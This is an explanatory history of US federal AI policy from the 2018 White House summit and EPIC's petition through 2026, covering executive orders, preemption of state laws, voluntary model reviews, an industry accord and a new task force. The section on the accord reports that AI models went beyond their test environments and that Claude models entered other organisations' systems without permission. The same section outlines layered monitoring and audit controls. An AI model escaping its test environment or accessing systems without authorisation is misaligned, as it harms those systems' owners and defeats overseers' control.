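The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018) came out on 26 September 2018, twelve weeks after the letter. In it, the office that coordinates federal computing research invited anyone to submit comments of up to ten pages by 26 October. The office asked only whether and how the government should revise its 2016 research plan, although EPIC announced the request as a consultation on "AI policy." The request omitted much of what the letter's six questions covered.

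| Question in the July letter | Room for it in the September request |
|---|---|
| What harms might AI cause, and how does the country address them now? | Only as a subject for research |
| Which laws govern AI, and are they adequate? | Only as a subject for research |
| How could companies and agencies be more transparent? | Not directly |
| Which technical measures would reduce the risks? | Yes, under safety, standards and testing |
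| What have other countries learned? | No |
| Which future trends matter? | Yes, where they affect research priorities |

EPIC later said that it had "successfully" petitioned for public input. The evidence for that is mostly the order of events. The committee had announced no plans to consult the public, the letter asked for an RFI, and one followed. Lawyers at the firm Hogan Lovells described the same sequence but did not say that one event caused the other (Hall, Brennan and colleagues (2018), in *National Science Foundation Seeks Comments on Artificial Intelligence*).

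The government would probably have revised the plan without EPIC. The notice does not mention the petition and gives AI's growing importance and continued investment as the reasons for an update. NITRD recorded that on 27 June, a week before the letter, the committee was already carrying out a recommendation from the 2016 plan. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Administration Seeks Comments on Updating the Nation’s AI Research and Development Strategic* (2018) treated the request as part of OSTP's own work on the update. The petition may have made the government more willing to ask the public first, but no document shows that it did.

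The consultation reached people who had not been at the summit. NITRD's list of respondents includes EPIC, OpenAI and private individuals, as well as Microsoft, IBM and Mannel of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, who had attended in May. A summary that EPIC (2020) obtained through its case against the security commission seems to cover the same responses. It lists EPIC and the ACM under "increase in transparency" and IBM, the American Medical Association and others under "explainability," so some of the interest in these subjects also came from industry.

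The government reported in its updated 2019 plan that commenters had often stressed trustworthy AI, including "fairness, ethics, accountability, and transparency," the four words that had been missing earlier.

### Public comment and binding rules

The July letter's signatories demanded to be heard and asked whether existing law was adequate, but they did not call for a new law. The administration could grant their request without abandoning any position Kratsios took in his speech.

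EPIC also wanted binding rules, and pursued them separately in Congress. In its August statement to the Senate it proposed:

- a commission on AI accountability and fairness
- a fairness assessment whenever an agency adopts an algorithm that uses personal data
- public notice of such systems
- a right to an explanation for anyone affected by an agency decision that relied on an algorithm
- an end to the use of trade secrecy to withhold these algorithms from FOIA requests

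Every item concerned the government's own use of AI. Congress could have passed them all and still left private companies as free to develop AI as Kratsios wanted, although firms that sold algorithms to agencies would have had to disclose more. EPIC directly conflicted with his position in December 2018, when it told the House Judiciary Committee that internet firms such as Google should also have to be transparent about their algorithms.

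Officials can use public comment to look for rules to remove as well as to develop new ones. In April 2025 OSTP, now directed by Kratsios, published more than 10,000 comments on a planned AI strategy, according to the White House (2025). Later that year it asked the public which regulations "hinder" the development and use of AI. EPIC (2025), which had asked OSTP to open a public consultation in 2018, asked it to withdraw this one because the question ignored the harm AI was already doing.

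## Federal AI policy from the summit to 2026

After the summit, the federal government kept the Select Committee, at least for a few years, and remained reluctant to write new rules for AI. Trump's first administration built on both the committee and that reluctance. President Joe Biden then required some AI companies to report to the government, and Trump ended that requirement when he returned to office in 2025. In 2026 his officials set up pre-release reviews of new AI models, which require the companies' consent.

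### The rest of Trump's first term

On 6 December 2018 the White House hosted a smaller meeting with the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Qualcomm, among others. Google, Microsoft and IBM had also attended the May summit, and Oracle had been on the list for it. The December agenda covered quantum computing and 5G as well as AI, and the White House announced no AI policy afterwards.

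The 2019 executive order has a much firmer link to the summit. On 11 February 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which launched an "American AI Initiative" and made the Select Committee its coordinator. The co-chairs could also decide which agencies had to carry it out, a power they did not have under the 2018 charter. Trump told agencies to:

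- give AI research priority in their budgets
- open more federal data and computing power to researchers
- support AI training through fellowships and apprenticeships
- help develop technical standards
- follow new guidance on regulating AI, which OMB was to write within 180 days

Most of these subjects had come up at the summit in May 2018, but that is weak evidence that the summit influenced the order. The order does not mention the summit, and Obama's officials had already recommended opening up training data in 2016. The committee is stronger evidence, because it did not exist until Kratsios announced it there. Like the summit, the order offered no new money. It went further than the summit by making civil liberties and privacy part of the policy and requiring OMB to publish its draft guidance for public comment.

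OMB issued the final guidance on 17 November 2020, about 15 months late. It told agencies to avoid steps that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth," to weigh the costs of a rule against its benefits, and to consider alternatives such as pilot projects and voluntary standards. Kratsios had made much the same case in his speech, but the guidance was more careful. Agencies could still regulate where the benefits justified it, and they had to consider ten principles, including public participation, fairness and transparency. The last two were among the four words that EPIC and its allies had found missing from the summit's summary report.

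The guidance also encouraged agencies to address state laws that were inconsistent or burdensome, an idea that Trump took much further in 2025. The guidance had little effect at the time. Agencies' plans for applying it were due in May 2021, after Trump had left office, and few agencies published one. It did not cover the government's own AI systems, which Trump addressed in a separate order in December 2020 that required agencies to publish lists of the AI they used. The lists came fairly close to the public notice that EPIC had asked Congress to require.

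The Senate confirmed Kratsios as the US chief technology officer in August 2019, and in July 2020 he also became the Pentagon's acting under secretary for research and engineering. After Trump's defeat he joined Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers.

### Biden's order and its revocation

Biden's officials also began with voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to test their models for dangers before release. Biden went further with Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require companies to tell the government when they trained very powerful models and to share the results of their safety tests. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that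 no model was publicly known to have passed at the time.

The duty to report was the sharpest break with the 2018 approach, but companies did not need a licence, so one that reported a worrying result could still release its model. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

The order also covered discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers. It created a White House AI Council that included the secretaries of labor, transportation, and health and human services, whose departments had no seat on the Select Committee in 2018. Around the same time, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to study and test advanced models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute examine their new models before release.

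Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It required officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that hindered American dominance in AI, and to write an action plan within 180 days. The reporting duty ended, but the institute remained. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its focus to national security and standards.

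### The AI Action Plan

The administration asked the public for comments on the plan, which OSTP had not done for the summit. The federal computing office that had handled the 2018 request published this one in February 2025. The comment period closed in mid-March, before the Senate confirmed Kratsios as OSTP's director, so he deserves little credit for it. The administration received more than 10,000 comments, which shows that public interest in AI had grown considerably, but not that the comments influenced the plan. Many came from writers and artists worried about copyright, which the plan does not address.

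Kratsios wrote the plan with David Sacks, an investor and Trump's special adviser on AI, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Published in July 2025, it set out more than 90 actions under three headings: faster innovation, more infrastructure such as data centres and power supply, and international leadership. The first item was removing "red tape." The plan also called for retraining workers, opening scientific datasets and giving researchers more computing power, all of which had come up in 2018.

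The plan differed most from the 2018 speech on risk. Kratsios had proposed no research into AI's dangers at the summit, but the plan called for work on making AI systems easier to understand and control, and for government tests of advanced models for national security risks. Members of both parties supported these proposals. Before its January 2026 hearing, the House Science Committee noted that a bipartisan House group had recommended wider access to computing power, AI education in schools and better evaluations.

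### The fight over state laws

At the summit, Kratsios had focused on federal rules. By 2025, several states had passed AI laws, but Congress had passed no comparable law. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the proposal from a budget bill.

Trump pursued the same aim by executive order on 11 December 2025. An order cannot cancel a state law, so this one relied on indirect pressure:

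- The Justice Department would set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list the laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.
- Kratsios and Sacks would draft a bill for Congress to override state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

The government followed through on at least the first of these. It joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California and New York still went ahead with laws on the most advanced models.

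Kratsios, who was helping to carry out the order, defended it before the House Science Committee in January 2026. The main argument for it was that companies, especially small ones, would struggle to follow 50 different sets of rules. Democrats objected that Trump was trying to do alone what Congress had refused to do, and that people would lose state protections with no federal ones to replace them. The difficulty of following 50 sets of rules is a good argument for a single national law, but a much weaker one for attacking state laws before a national law exists, which is where the Democrats' second objection is strongest.

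### Voluntary reviews of new models

The administration's position on advanced models shifted in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could apparently find security weaknesses in much of the world's software. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI in front of technology executives on 21 May, but he cancelled because he disliked the text and did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead. He signed a version without ceremony on 2 June, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

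Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. They would also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model," according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers could then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine such a model before release. The law firm Alston & Bird pointed out that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or permits for AI models.

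Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), called this the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before release. This was a change for Trump, but the Commerce Department had made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under Biden. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order while accusing the administration of having "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled." His criticism was accurate about the reporting duty, which Trump had revoked, but less so about testing, because the institute that did it had continued under a new name.

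Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but thought it was too vague about which models qualified. He worried that the NSA's director could use that discretion against companies in dispute with the government, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the Pentagon over a contract.

Secrecy made this problem worse. Officials finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework. Semafor reported that companies left out of a private briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October. It is unclear how far those reviews followed the June framework, because the government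 had been evaluating models before the framework was finished.

### The accord with AI companies

During the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models had gone beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence", the administration's new name for all AI.

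The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Google, Meta (then called Facebook) and Nvidia had also taken part in the 2018 summit, but Microsoft and Amazon, which had been there too, did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.
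2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

At the summit, the government had not asked the companies for anything like this accord, but it created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

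On 3 December the administration met the companies again and set deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each would also "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by the January date. The deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they reveal little so far about the quality of the checks, since hiring an auditor doesn't mean publishing an audit. The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

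### The task force and the 2018 committee

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate federal AI policy. The other three leaders were Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

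The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, so it should finish around 12 February 2027. It has little in common with the Select Committee beyond being a group of senior officials:

| | Select Committee (2018) | Task force (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Officials from OSTP, NSF and DARPA | The heads of intelligence, the FTC and the personnel office, and the Pentagon's technology chief |
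| Reports to | The NSTC | Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles |
| Main job | Coordinate federal AI research | Recommend how the government should handle AI, and follow up the accord |
| Subject | Research, data and computing | Cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models |
| Dealings with companies | Occasional advice | Regular meetings and a system for reporting incidents |
| Planned life | About two and a half years | 120 days |

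In 2020, Kratsios was acting under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael now holds. The post also carried a seat on the Select Committee. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael is building the system through which companies will warn the government of hacks and other failures. Yet Curi counted him among the officials most wary of new regulation, while Bessent and Wiles had encouraged some oversight.

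Like the committee, the task force has no legal authority of its own, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. But its members have far more power over companies. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law, whereas the 2018 committee's leaders mostly funded research. In October the task force's leaders warned companies that late incident reports and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated," but they announced no new rules to back up the warning.

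Trump also said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The 2018 charter mentioned only private-sector groups.

Kratsios is not one of the four leaders, but he still has some influence over AI policy. He was OSTP's director in early November 2026, when Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, disputed his claim that science is slowing down and that companies should take a larger part in it. Trump's September order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence," and the task force has asked the president's council of science advisers to report on AI's risks. Under a January 2025 order, Kratsios's position made him a co-chair of that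 council.

### Kupor's argument and the case for binding law

Kupor has given the clearest recent defence of avoiding new AI laws. He told Axios that the worst course would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it that have unintended effects. Kratsios made a similar argument in 2018 when he claimed that central rules could never keep up. Kupor was more open to regulation, though, and suggested that several agencies might end up regulating AI. Where Kratsios had talked of "imaginary beasts," Kupor said the government had to take the public's worries seriously.

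Like Kratsios's claim, his argument is much weaker against general duties, and the accord consists of general duties. Congress could require monitoring, outside audits and reports to the board without fixing any technical knowledge in law. The accord even states that these measures may eventually make sense as laws or regulations.

Kupor and other officials also believe that audits and reports to boards trigger securities law, with consequences as serious as those of ordinary government oversight. That may encourage honesty, but securities law mainly protects investors from being misled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." A company can give investors such a warning and still release a dangerous model.

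Those who want binding law disagree about how strict it should be. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme before release, with heavy fines for those that refused. In June 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a milder national law requiring companies to publish how they test for and handle serious risks. He signed the 2026 accord but called it only "a start," while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility." OpenAI's Chris Lehane, responding to the June order, said safety frameworks should develop through "democratic institutions," which fits legislation better than private agreements but commits the company to very little.

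A law would bind even companies that did not sign the accord, and it would still apply if a signatory changed its mind. It could also answer Londoño's complaint, because Congress would have to define which models the government may examine and what officials may do with them. The main risk is that Congress would write those rules badly and be slow to correct them. Pillsbury reported that a bipartisan draft released in Congress around the time of the June order would have combined a federal framework with a temporary override of some state AI laws. Supporters of a national law therefore have to decide how much state protection they would give up for it.
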